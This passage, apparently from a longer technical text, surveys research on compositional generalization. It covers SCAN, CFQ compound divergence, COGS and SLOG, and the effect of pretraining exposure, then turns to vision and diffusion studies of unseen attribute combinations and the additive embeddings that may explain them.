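*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a language of navigation commands. A network reads a command such as "jump twice" and has to output the actions JUMP JUMP. Other words change the direction ("left", "around"), repeat an action ("thrice") or join two commands ("and", "after"). The 13 words make 20,910 commands, each with one correct output.

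Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on different parts of this list. The table shows the best accuracy any of their network designs reached.

| Commands they left out of training | What is new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | The command as a whole | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | The length of the output | 20.8% |
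| All longer commands with "turn left" | "Turn left" together with other words | 90.3% |
| All longer commands with "jump" | "Jump" together with other words | 1.2% |

The test commands in the first row are unsampled members of a known population, since each had the same chance of being in the training set. Networks handle this kind of novelty easily. When trained on only 4% of all commands, they still got about 93% of the rest right. In the other three rows, the test commands are outside the support, because the researchers' procedure could never have put them in the training set. All 13 words still occur in training in every row, so the test commands have compositional support at the level of words, but accuracy ranges from 1% to nearly 100%.

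The large gap between "turn left" and "jump" is surprising, because Lake and Baroni withheld the two in the same way. They explain that "walk left" also produces a left turn, so that action often appeared within longer output sequences in training, whereas JUMP appeared only as a complete output. The words "turn" and "left" also occur separately in longer commands, such as "turn right twice" and "walk left and jump left". The "turn left" test therefore withheld much less than its description suggests.

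The "jump" test also shows the limits of additive completion. The training commands "run", "run twice" and "jump" connect "jump" to "twice", as the priced toys connected green to cube. Additive completion starts with the two RUNs from "run twice", subtracts the RUN from "run" and adds the JUMP from "jump", so it predicts one RUN and one JUMP for "jump twice". The right answer is two JUMPs, because "twice" doubles whatever the verb contributes. The data determine that answer only for a learner that considers multiplicative rules.

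Lake and Baroni concede that the test may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. The network's internal vectors support this. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the vector for "look", but the closest match for "jump" in the whole training set reached only 0.15. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not improve so gradually.

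A high score also doesn't prove that the network learned a rule. In a typical run of the "turn left" experiment, the network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. In the length test, telling the network how many actions to produce raised the best score from 20.8% to 60.2%. Accuracy still fell from 96% for outputs of 24 actions to 23% for outputs of 48, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

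Lake and Baroni accept that one could read their results as confirming that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They add that the two distributions would be quite similar for a model that represented commands by their rules. The size of the distribution shift in the "jump" test therefore depends on how the commands are described, as it does for the sentence that is new as a whole but made of familiar letters.

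### Compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) quantified this kind of novelty in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They call the basic parts of an example atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. In their view, a good test has about the same distribution of atoms as the training set but as different a distribution of compounds as possible. If a model learns from "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", one might test it on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?".

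To compare two distributions they use the Chernoff coefficient,

C<sub>α</sub>(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup> q<sub>k</sub><sup>1−α</sup>,

where p<sub>k</sub> is the frequency of item k in training and q<sub>k</sub> its frequency in the test. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no items in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds.

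An exponent of 0.5 weights the two sets equally and penalises any mismatch in frequency, which suits the atoms because their frequencies should match. For compounds, Keysers and colleagues care more about whether a compound occurs in training than about how often. If a compound's training frequency drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, its term in the sum keeps 63% of its value with an exponent of 0.1, but only 10% with an exponent of 0.5. If the compound disappears from training, its term is zero with either exponent.

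In the small example of coloured shapes, the atoms are the colours and shapes, and the only compounds are colour-shape pairs. The training set again contains the six familiar pairs in equal numbers.

| Test set | Atom divergence | Compound divergence (α = 0.1) | The same with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six familiar pairs equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% red cubes, other familiar pairs equally | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
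| Half familiar pairs, half missing pairs | 0 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Only the three missing pairs | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the third row, each familiar pair has a frequency of 1/6 in training and 1/12 in the test. The pairs missing from training add nothing, so the coefficient is 6 × (1/6)<sup>0.1</sup> × (1/12)<sup>0.9</sup> = 0.54. With α = 0.5, the set of red cubes would count as slightly more divergent than this test set, although it contains no new pairs. With α = 0.1, the set of red cubes is only a quarter as divergent. Its atom divergence also exceeds the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set for a fair test.

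All these numbers depend on the choice of atoms. Suppose a language had nine unrelated names for the nine kinds of object, and someone took those names as the atoms. Even with the same pictures, the atom divergence in the last row would be 1, so the test would consist of unseen values and would not qualify under the method.

Keysers and colleagues had a good reason for their choice of atoms and compounds, because they wrote the grammar. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who made them. A model has to turn each question into a query that would find the answer in a database. A program generated the questions and queries from a list of rules and recorded which rules it used. The rules are the atoms, and groups of rules that feed into one another are the compounds. Since a large compound contains many smaller ones,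 Keysers and colleagues weight the compounds to reduce double counting.

| How they split CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Test query patterns that also occur in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 73% |
| By query pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0% |
| By length of query | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0% |
| For maximum compound divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 2–8% |

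A query pattern here is a query with the names and properties blanked out. In the second row, every test pattern is new, but the compound divergence is almost zero because the smaller pieces of those patterns are common in the training data. Even in the random split, every test question is new as a whole, since no two questions in CFQ differ only in their names. A question can therefore be new as a whole, in its pattern or in its compounds. These are three different properties, and the third appears to affect the networks' performance most.

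Three kinds of network scored 97% to 99% on the random split and averaged 15% to 19% on the splits with maximum divergence, though both kinds of split had about 96,000 training questions. When Keysers and colleagues split SCAN in the same two ways, the scores were about 100% and 1% to 6%. They also made a series of splits with intermediate divergences and found that accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. For CFQ, divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (measured by R²), while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%.

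This is some of the best evidence that "out of distribution" can be a useful notion for discrete inputs. Given a list of atoms, we can measure how novel a test set is, and that measure predicts how badly a network will do. But it predicts average accuracy over a whole test set, not performance on single questions, and it is less exact than you would expect from the R². On one of the three hardest splits, the networks scored between 29% and 37%. The average across all three was below 19%, so the other two must have averaged under 14%, even though the three divergences are almost the same. The measure evidently leaves out something that greatly affects accuracy.

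Because nobody has a list of rules for questions that people wrote, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, define atoms and compounds only on the output side, where the query language has a known syntax. In GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, "longest" and "river" are atoms of the query, and "longest(river)" is a compound. They keep the formula for compound divergence but relax the condition on atoms, requiring only that each one appear in training at least once. An atom can therefore be rare in training and common in the test, so the test can include a shift in atom frequencies as well as unseen combinations.

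Their definition also measures novelty in the answer rather than the question. If one person asks for "towns" and another for "cities", the correct query is the same, so the wording doesn't affect the divergence. A question in entirely unfamiliar language counts as familiar if its query has familiar parts. And since the measure requires the correct query, a deployed system can't use it to check whether a question it has just received is new. Shaw and colleagues also found that a method's score on SCAN poorly predicts its performance on questions from people, so success with one set of atoms may not carry over to another.

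### New roles and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020) chose the gaps between training and test themselves in *COGS*. They object that a split with high compound divergence may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, and that its compounds may only be rarer in training than in the test. In their dataset, the tested combinations never occur in training. A model has to translate an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. The test has 21,000 sentences, 1,000 for each of 21 kinds of gap.

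Eighteen of the gaps are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" appears in one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and in the test it is the object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The other three gaps are structural. In one, phrases like "on the table" describe only objects in training but describe subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two involve nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, and test sentences have three to twelve. The grammar that produced the training data could not generate a third level, so these test sentences are outside the support of the training distribution, even though each extra level only applies a familiar rule once more.

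Kim and Linzen trained three networks from scratch. The networks got 96% to 99% of new sentences of the familiar kinds right, but only 16% to 35% of the sentences with gaps. Nearly all their successes on the sentences with gaps were lexical. Giving the networks 100 examples of each controlled word instead of one helped a lot with the lexical gaps but not at all with the structural ones. When a sentence had more levels than those in training, the networks usually failed by ending their output too early.

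It is unclear whether a model that fails on the structural gaps is making a mistake, because the training data fit English and a language in which only objects can take a phrase like "on the plate" equally well. Kim and Linzen point out that some gaps in English are real. People say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "gave" allows both. A learner that filled every gap would get "donate" wrong. Linguistic data therefore raise the same problem as the folder of coloured shapes, since a missing combination may be unsampled or outside the support. COGS contains only gaps that English allows a speaker to fill, but the networks' training data did not show this.

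Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare a COGS task that models generally solve with one on which no current model makes any progress, and argue that the difference reflects deep properties of the tasks. Results from recent specialised systems are consistent with this. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a parser that scores 100% on all 18 lexical gaps and 0% on the phrases that move from object to subject. The paper attributes the failure to the parser having to perform an operation to the left of the verb that it never performed in training. "The cake on the table burned" is an unseen combination if the atoms are words, phrases and grammatical roles, but it contains an unseen value if they are operations with a direction. Under the second description, the parser's failure is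 much less surprising.

Accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) notes that an equivalent notation for the logical forms raised the accuracy of small Transformers on structural gaps from about zero to low but positive values. The paper also argues that a Transformer can in principle solve these cases, so the obstacle is learning the solution from the data. Changing the notation doesn't change which English sentences are missing from training, so at least part of the failure is not due to the novelty of the input.

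### Words that pretrained models had already met

All of these controls assume that the model was trained only on the benchmark's training set. This was true of the networks in the original experiments, but not of pretrained models, which are trained on a large part of the web before they see the first COGS sentence. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining greatly improves scores on SCAN and COGS, and T5, a model from Google, reached about 83% on COGS. But T5 was trained on a trillion tokens of English web text, which almost certainly include sentences in which somebody likes, sees or runs over a hedgehog. The use of "hedgehog" as an object in "The baby liked the hedgehog" is therefore new relative to the COGS training set, but almost certainly not relative to all of T5's training data.

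"Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models", a follow-up to COGS, measured how much this matters. It compares the problem to an experiment in which children had to form the plural of "wug", an invented word. A correct plural for "slug" would have proved little, because the child might have heard "slugs" before. The researchers therefore replaced the controlled words in COGS in two ways. In one, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In the other, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, each with a new embedding that had not been pretrained. They then trained T5 on the altered COGS data until it had learned every example with a controlled word.

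The study also included a control set of new sentences in which the replaced words keep the role they had in training. This separates the difficulty of a strange word from the difficulty of a new role.

| Controlled words | Familiar role | Lexical gaps | Whole COGS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words ("hedgehog") | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Invented strings ("bahufowu") | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
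| New tokens, random starting embeddings | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| New tokens, average or unused embeddings | 38–40% | 7% | 6% |

The score on the whole test falls by 14 to 77 percentage points, depending on the replacement. With the best of the new tokens, it falls by 51. The researchers conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

The two replacements seem to reveal different problems, however. With invented strings, T5 did about as badly when the word kept its familiar role as when it took a new one. The drop in performance therefore seems to come from handling odd words, and there's no sign that T5 needed earlier exposure to "hedgehog" as an object. With new tokens, the new role causes a large further drop. A smaller T5 even did worse with full pretraining (28%) than with none (75%). Missing exposure alone can't easily explain that result,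 since the version without pretraining had even less exposure to the words. Pretraining seems to have made the network depend on a kind of embedding that the new tokens lacked.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment with replaced words and confirmed the main pattern. The scores of pretrained models fell sharply, while those of models without pretraining did not. But Orhan's results suggest that pretraining teaches something about structure as well as about particular words. Models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, also did better than models trained from scratch on SCAN and COGS, which are both in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse. Code contains a good deal of English, including words like "jump" and "run", so these results can't entirely rule out that the models benefited from having seen the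 words before.

### Scores of recent language models

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open language models on the original splits. They compared ordinary training on correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. The ranges below cover both methods.

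| Test | Networks in the original papers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 21% (best) | 12–23% | 18–23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90% (best) | 69–72% | 78–79% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 15–19% | 81–84% | 79–81% |
| COGS | 16–35% | 81–84% | 82–83% |

At a compound divergence of 0.7 on CFQ, the networks of 2019 almost always failed, but these models do far better. The relation between divergence and accuracy therefore depends on the generation of systems as well as on the data. On longer SCAN outputs, however, the best of these models, which have billions of parameters, scores less than three points above a small recurrent network from 2018. Reinforcement learning helped Llama most on these longer outputs, raising its score from 12% to 23%, and added only a few points elsewhere.

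COGS scores overstate how well models generalize, because lexical gaps make up 18 of the 21 kinds of gap, or 86% of the test. A model could score in the low eighties by solving nearly all of them and none of the structural ones. T5 had roughly that profile, as did a 2023 system by Lake and Baroni that was trained on many small tasks to learn how to combine parts. *Exploring Compositional Generalization* reports that this system scored over 99% on the lexical gaps and 0% on the structural ones. Researchers therefore now also use SLOG, which adds 17 kinds of structural gap, including ones with relative clauses and questions, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026).

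Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026. Developers rarely let outsiders train those systems on a chosen split, so researchers usually put a few examples in the prompt instead. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models this way, with five to eight examples for SCAN and ten for COGS. Larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 generally did better than small ones. On MiniSCAN, a related test with 14 examples, six of the models got 17% of the answers right when they reasoned in writing first. They worked out the right rules and applied them correctly in only 5% of cases, so some of the right answers did not come from the right rules. Results from such prompts are not comparable with the older scores, because the examples did not follow the original splits and a prompt might or might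 not include "jump twice". Zheng and colleagues also warn that SCAN may have been in the models' training data, which is plausible because Lake and Baroni published the whole dataset online.

Other systems achieve near-perfect scores, but with extra help. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) observes that such methods need either additional training data or drastic changes to the network, which nobody has shown to work beyond these tests. The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), for example, reaches 99.6% on SCAN. It was trained on randomly generated grammars and receives a specification of SCAN's grammar at test time, so it only has to apply the rules, whereas Lake and Baroni's networks also had to discover them.

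For most pretrained models, the old splits no longer guarantee that anything in the test is new. Fu and Liu define their tests by requiring that no type of combination in the test also occurs in training, but they can enforce this only for the data they supply. If a developer doesn't disclose a model's other training data, outsiders can't check whether that data meets the requirement. For some open models, researchers can search a public pretraining corpus for the test items.

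The effect of pretraining exposure can also be checked indirectly. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that pretrained models may have met its withheld combinations, and compares their scores on those combinations with their scores on a random split of the same data. If pretraining had made the withheld combinations as familiar as the rest, the two scores should be similar, but the models did much worse on the withheld ones. Those items could be harder for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that exposure, which may explain success on an old split, can't explain failure, because it should have helped. The low scores on long SCAN outputs therefore remain informative even if Llama was trained on all of SCAN.

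Length has become a popular test partly because it's easy to make an input much longer than anything in a model's additional training. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In one task, the training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and the test texts up to 4 million. When the model had to read the text directly, its scores on short tasks rose during training but its scores on long ones did not keep up. The results were much better with a "harness", a program that stores the text outside the model and lets the model write code to cut it up and send the pieces to copies of itself. With the harness, scores on long tasks closely followed scores on short ones.

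Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that each call to the model is "locally in-distribution" although the task as a whole is not. The idea resembles Li's condition that every step of a computation should be familiar. But in a footnote, they define "in-distribution" prompts as those a model can reasonably answer, whether or not it trained on anything similar. On that definition, the explanation comes close to saying that the model solves the long task because it can solve the pieces. They also offer a more independent test, which counts the tokens shared between the model's steps on long tasks and its steps in training. Under the best harness, similar steps generally went with similar scores. Under another harness, the model had learned habits that were enough for short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the text, and it repeated them on long inputs, where they failed.

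## Experiments with unseen combinations of objects and attributes

A SCAN command either contains the word "jump" or doesn't, and the network receives the word as a separate unit. With a photograph, the network receives only pixels. People add the yes-or-no label "cat" afterwards, and two photographs of cats almost never have the same pixels. The photographs also differ in background, lighting and distance from the camera, so a researcher who withholds one pairing of object and attribute can easily change several of these at once.

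### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which take a picture when they sense heat or movement. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected pictures from twenty camera traps. They trained systems on pictures from a handful of locations, then tested how well the systems could find and name animals at other locations. The systems did poorly there, especially at naming the animals.

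Suppose a test picture shows a deer, and deer also appear in training. If we describe the picture by species and camera, it has an unseen value, because the camera is new. It would be an unseen combination if the camera had appeared in training but had photographed only rabbits. If we instead describe the location by its parts, such as sand, scrub and darkness, each part may occur in training, and the picture is then an unseen combination. By Ahmed and Courville's standard, nothing relevant is new, since the task is to name the species. The poor results suggest that the classifiers had used the location as a clue to the species.

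In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attribute the sometimes catastrophic loss of accuracy in new regions to changed backgrounds and to species that were absent from training. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't name a species that isn't on the list, however well it handles new backgrounds. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) deliberately combines a new region with new species, so a single accuracy figure for it mixes errors from both causes. Scoring the familiar species separately would isolate the effect of the new region.

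Cropping a picture to the animal removes most of the background, but it doesn't separate "deer" from the conditions in which the deer was photographed. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the Terra Incognita pictures, lists problems that affect the animal's pixels: poor light at night, motion blur, plants in front of the animal, and animals very close to the lens.

*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) tested an object detector, a program that locates and names objects, on scenes containing objects that don't belong there. The researchers picked two photographs at random, pasted an object from one into the other, and compared what the detector found before and after. The detector had an average precision of 43% on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. When the researchers moved an elephant around a picture of a living room, the detector missed it in many positions. Pasting a bear into another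 picture could make the detector report a kite, a knife or a mobile phone it had not reported before.

The detector found the elephant in some positions and missed it in others. The odd pairing of elephant and living room can't explain this difference, because every version shows the same elephant in the same room, with only the position and the neighbouring pixels changed. Pasting the elephant into the image also leaves edges that no camera would produce. A pasted chair would have similar edges without the odd pairing, so comparing it with the elephant would help to separate the effect of the edges from the effect of the pairing.

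### More pictures or more pairings

Neither study controlled everything that came with the object. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) mainly used computer-generated pictures, in which they could set each attribute separately. Two attributes with n values each give a grid of n² pairs. Each value appears in k pairs in training, so there are nk familiar pairs and n(n − k) missing ones. The six familiar pairs of colour and shape are the case n = 3 and k = 2.

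Each pair appears in many pictures that differ in other ways. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, eight familiar pairs in eight positions and twelve rotations make 768 pictures. A new picture of a familiar pair is therefore usually unsampled, whereas the missing pairs are outside the support. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name both attributes. They kept the version of each network that did best on the test itself. A developer couldn't do this in practice, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

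With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs. On missing pairs of digit and colour, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing. The networks had probably learned to treat colour as evidence about the digit. In the world of coloured shapes, red objects in training are cubes or cones but never spheres, so a network that uses colour as a clue to shape will rule out the right answer for a red sphere. In every dataset, though, accuracy for at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%.

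More pictures of the same pairs did not solve the problem. In the main test, Uselis and colleagues increased the number of training pictures fourfold, to 30,000, for two datasets and used up to 120,000 for two others, but accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on pairs missing from the training pictures.

But that test used n = 3 and k = 1, which is like training only on red cubes, blue spheres and green cones. The colour label and the shape label then always change together, and nothing in the data shows which of them is about colour. If a network learns the same rule for both labels, it can get at most one of them right for a red sphere, so its average accuracy can't exceed 50% however many pictures it is trained on. An additional experiment with photographs of real objects is better evidence because it used k = 2, and more pictures of the same pairs still didn't help.

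More pairings and more values for each attribute did help. The table shows accuracy on missing pairs for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. FunnySprites is a set of irregular shapes that the researchers made for this study.

| Dataset | Familiar pairs per value | Training pictures | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
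| Colored MNIST | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | not given | 57.3% |

In the last two rows, each value is missing only one of its 14 partners, but the networks still make many mistakes. The transformer even scores lower with twice as many pictures.

### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues also examined the networks' embeddings. They asked whether a fresh linear classifier, trained on all pairs, could read off both attributes, and whether the embeddings had a linear factorisation. In a linear factorisation, each embedding is a sum of one vector per attribute value:

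f(green cube) = u<sub>green</sub> + u<sub>cube</sub>.

They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that such sums reproduce. When training covered less than about 10% of the pairs, the fresh classifier was less than 80% accurate, and the original network was at chance level on missing pairs. At 25% to 75% coverage, the fresh classifier was perfect, but the original network scored only 60% to 80% on missing pairs. So the embeddings contained the information needed to classify those pairs, but a classifier trained only on familiar pairs often failed to use it. Above 75% coverage, R² rose above 0.8, and accuracy on missing pairs exceeded 90% for most datasets.

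A linear factorisation is useful because it lets additive completion work on embeddings, as it does on toy prices. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the factorisation is exact and the vectors point in sufficiently independent directions, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that classifies every missing pair correctly.

The proof assumes that the first value of one attribute appears with the first and second values of the other, the second with the second and third, and so on, until the last appears with the last and the first. It also assumes that each of these pairs has the same number of pictures. For n = 3, this pattern is the ring of six familiar pairs.

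The proof contains a small error, the claim that the 2n sums determine all 2n vectors. As with the toy prices, the sums alone don't show how much belongs to the colour and how much to the shape. But the vectors in the proof are centred, so the vectors for each attribute add up to zero, which determines the split. The embeddings of the missing pairs are the same however the sums are split.

Two combinations per value are enough for the ring pattern in the proof, but not for every pattern. Suppose red and blue each appear with cubes and spheres, while green and yellow each appear with cones and cylinders. Every value occurs in two combinations, but the data form two separate pieces and fail the connectivity condition for additive completion. They don't determine the embedding of a red cone, for example.

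The theorem also assumes the factorisation, including for the missing pairs. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch came close to a factorisation only when they had seen more than three quarters of the pairs, which left few to predict. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two combinations per value are enough to learn a good embedding, though they may be enough to use one.

Pretrained networks can avoid this problem because they have already learned their embeddings from other pictures. Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures without labels. They estimated the vectors from two combinations per value and used those vectors to classify the remaining combinations. In every dataset, the best model classified at least one attribute with more than 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect.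 CLIP was best with colour, and DINOv2 with shape, size and orientation.

They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on top of the frozen networks. On FunnySprites, the best probe's accuracy for a large DINO model rose from 70% when trained on a quarter of the pairs to 95% when trained on 93% of them. For CLIP, it rose from 64% to 84%. Linear probes reached only 86% for DINO and 76% for CLIP, so some of the information was not in linear form. In all these tests, the "missing" pairs were left out of the probe's training data, but the networks' pretraining data may have included them.

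### Why embeddings might have to be additive

In a second paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) start instead from a model that handles every unseen combination and ask what its embeddings must look like. They consider a fixed network with a linear readout, meaning one linear classifier for each attribute. They specify which sets of combinations are acceptable training data for the readout and impose three requirements.

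The first is divisibility, which means that the readout must be able to give every combination its own region of the embedding space. Suppose each embedding is a single number and there are two yes-or-no attributes. Each classifier splits the number line at one point. Two points make three regions, but there are four combinations, so at least one combination has no region. In general, k attributes need at least k dimensions. The number of values per attribute doesn't affect this minimum, and the paper shows a layout with 12 values for each of three attributes, or 1,728 combinations, in three dimensions.

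Transferability means that a readout trained on any acceptable training set must classify all combinations correctly. Stability means that readouts trained on different acceptable training sets must also give the same probabilities, so if one readout assigns a picture a 90% probability of being red, another can't assign it 60%.

A small example shows how these requirements restrict the geometry. There are two colours and two shapes, and any three of the four combinations are an acceptable training set. The red cube is at (0, 0) and the blue cube is at (2, 0). When a straight line can separate the training examples, training tends towards the boundary as far as possible from both classes.

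| Layout | Red sphere | Blue sphere | Result for colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | The boundary is x = 1 whichever combination is missing |
| Stretched | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | The boundary is x = 1 without the blue sphere but x = 1.5 without the blue cube |
| Leaning | (1.5, 1) | (3.5, 1) | Without the red sphere, the boundary is x = 1, so the red sphere counts as blue |

The stretched layout is not additive, because changing red to blue moves a cube by 2 and a sphere by 3. Its colour readout still gets all four combinations right, but the boundary moves, so the readout is unstable. When the red sphere is missing from training, the shape readout misclassifies it as a cube. The leaning layout is additive, but its colour and shape changes are not at right angles, and transfer fails. Only the rectangle meets every requirement.

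The paper proves this for any number of yes-or-no attributes. An acceptable training set can be any set with one more than half of all the combinations, or an anchor, such as a red cube, plus one combination for each attribute that differs from the anchor only in that attribute. The proof uses sets of the second kind, in which only one example differs from the anchor in colour. That example must therefore be among those nearest to the colour boundary. Each combination is that lone example for some choice of anchor. Since stability keeps the boundary fixed when the anchor changes, every combination must be equally far from it.

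Comparing neighbouring training sets then shows that the nearest point to any combination across the colour boundary is its counterpart with only the colour changed. A change of colour therefore always moves the embedding by the same vector, straight across that boundary. A change of shape can't alter the distance to the boundary, so it must move the embedding parallel to the boundary, at right angles to the change of colour. The paper also proves the converse, that additive embeddings in which these changes are at right angles are enough for this kind of generalisation.

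"Requires" in the title is accurate only under the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers only attributes with two values, so it does not apply to three colours and three shapes. It assumes that the network stays fixed while the readout is retrained on different data, although developers usually train a network once, on one dataset. It also assumes perfect and stable results from every acceptable training set. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. The theorem implies nothing about the embeddings of a model that gets 95% of unseen combinations right.

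The evidence from real models is correlational. The tests covered versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (another model that learns from pictures and captions) on three datasets, and extended the condition to attributes with more than two values. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so the embeddings of trained models are partly additive. Changes in different attributes were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 (0 means a right angle), compared with 0.32 for a network with random weights.

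Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on combinations that their probes were not trained on. In the main comparison, the probes learned from 10% of the combinations, but the correlation held for other percentages too. This does not show that additivity causes the better accuracy, since better training might improve both. The correlation is also less surprising because R² was calculated over whole datasets, including the held-out combinations, so a high R² already means that those combinations follow the same pattern as the rest.

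### Asking a model to draw what it never saw

An image generator has to produce the missing combination instead of recognising it. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, on pictures with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Each picture had two objects of different colours, and the three shapes and three colours gave 54 combinations, with 1,000 pictures of each. The reachability of a combination is the share of generated pictures that show it, according to separate classifiers. When the training data included all 54 combinations, reachability was above 90% when the researchers asked for a combination in words.

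They call a combination out of distribution if no training picture shows it. It is compositionally out of distribution if each value occurs in training in the position it has in the test picture. It is positionally out of distribution if some value never occurs in that position in training, but rearranging the values gives a combination that does occur. For example, a red triangle behind a green square is positionally out of distribution if no training picture has a red object at the back but some picture shows the reverse arrangement. As with the hedgehog that appears only as a subject in COGS, red at the back is an unseen combination if the atoms are "red" and "back", and an unseen value if "red at the back" is a single atom.

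To create the compositional case, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made the object at the back blue if and only if it was a circle. They then asked the model for blue triangles and red circles at the back. A person could work out what "blue" and "circle" mean from the objects at the front, where the two occur separately, but the model failed when it was given only the caption.

Next, they added pictures in which the object at the back was blue but not a circle. Reachability rose quickly for such objects, and it also tended to rise for circles in other colours, which they had not added. They suggest that the model learns what a circle is partly from objects that are not circles. Additive completion gives a more specific explanation. In the original data, blue appears only with circles and the other colours only with the other shapes, so the data form two separate pieces. Adding a single blue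 triangle joins the pieces, and a red triangle minus a blue triangle plus a blue circle then gives a red circle.

Steering worked better than captions. Steering keeps the model's weights fixed and adds a vector either to its encoding of the caption or to a layer in the middle of the network. In the compositional case, steering gave moderately high reachability. In the positional case where the training data had no squares at the front, steering the caption's encoding produced the right picture more than half the time. In other positional cases, every method had reachability close to zero.

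The steering vector, however, was fitted to pictures of the target combination. The combination was outside the support of the model's training distribution, but the procedure as a whole used examples of it. Success therefore shows that the trained model can draw the combination when given the right steering vector, which is a weaker result than showing that it can construct the combination from familiar parts.

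When the study made a value rarer, its reachability declined slowly until the value appeared in about 1% of the training pictures, and then fell sharply. A value that is in the support but very rare can thus be almost as hard to reach as one with probability zero. The study also kept the pictures the same but left an attribute out of the training captions. Requests for that attribute's values then succeeded about as often as chance, so a model can train on pictures of red triangles without learning a usable link to the word "red".

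### Counting how many features differ

The studies above mostly sort combinations by whether they appear in the training data. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) also measure how far each missing combination is from that data. A network receives a small picture of one object and an instruction, and must produce the changed picture. In the "Translate" task, the object is a square or a cross, its color is red or blue, and the instruction is to move it up or left. These choices make eight combinations, which we can think of as the corners of a cube.

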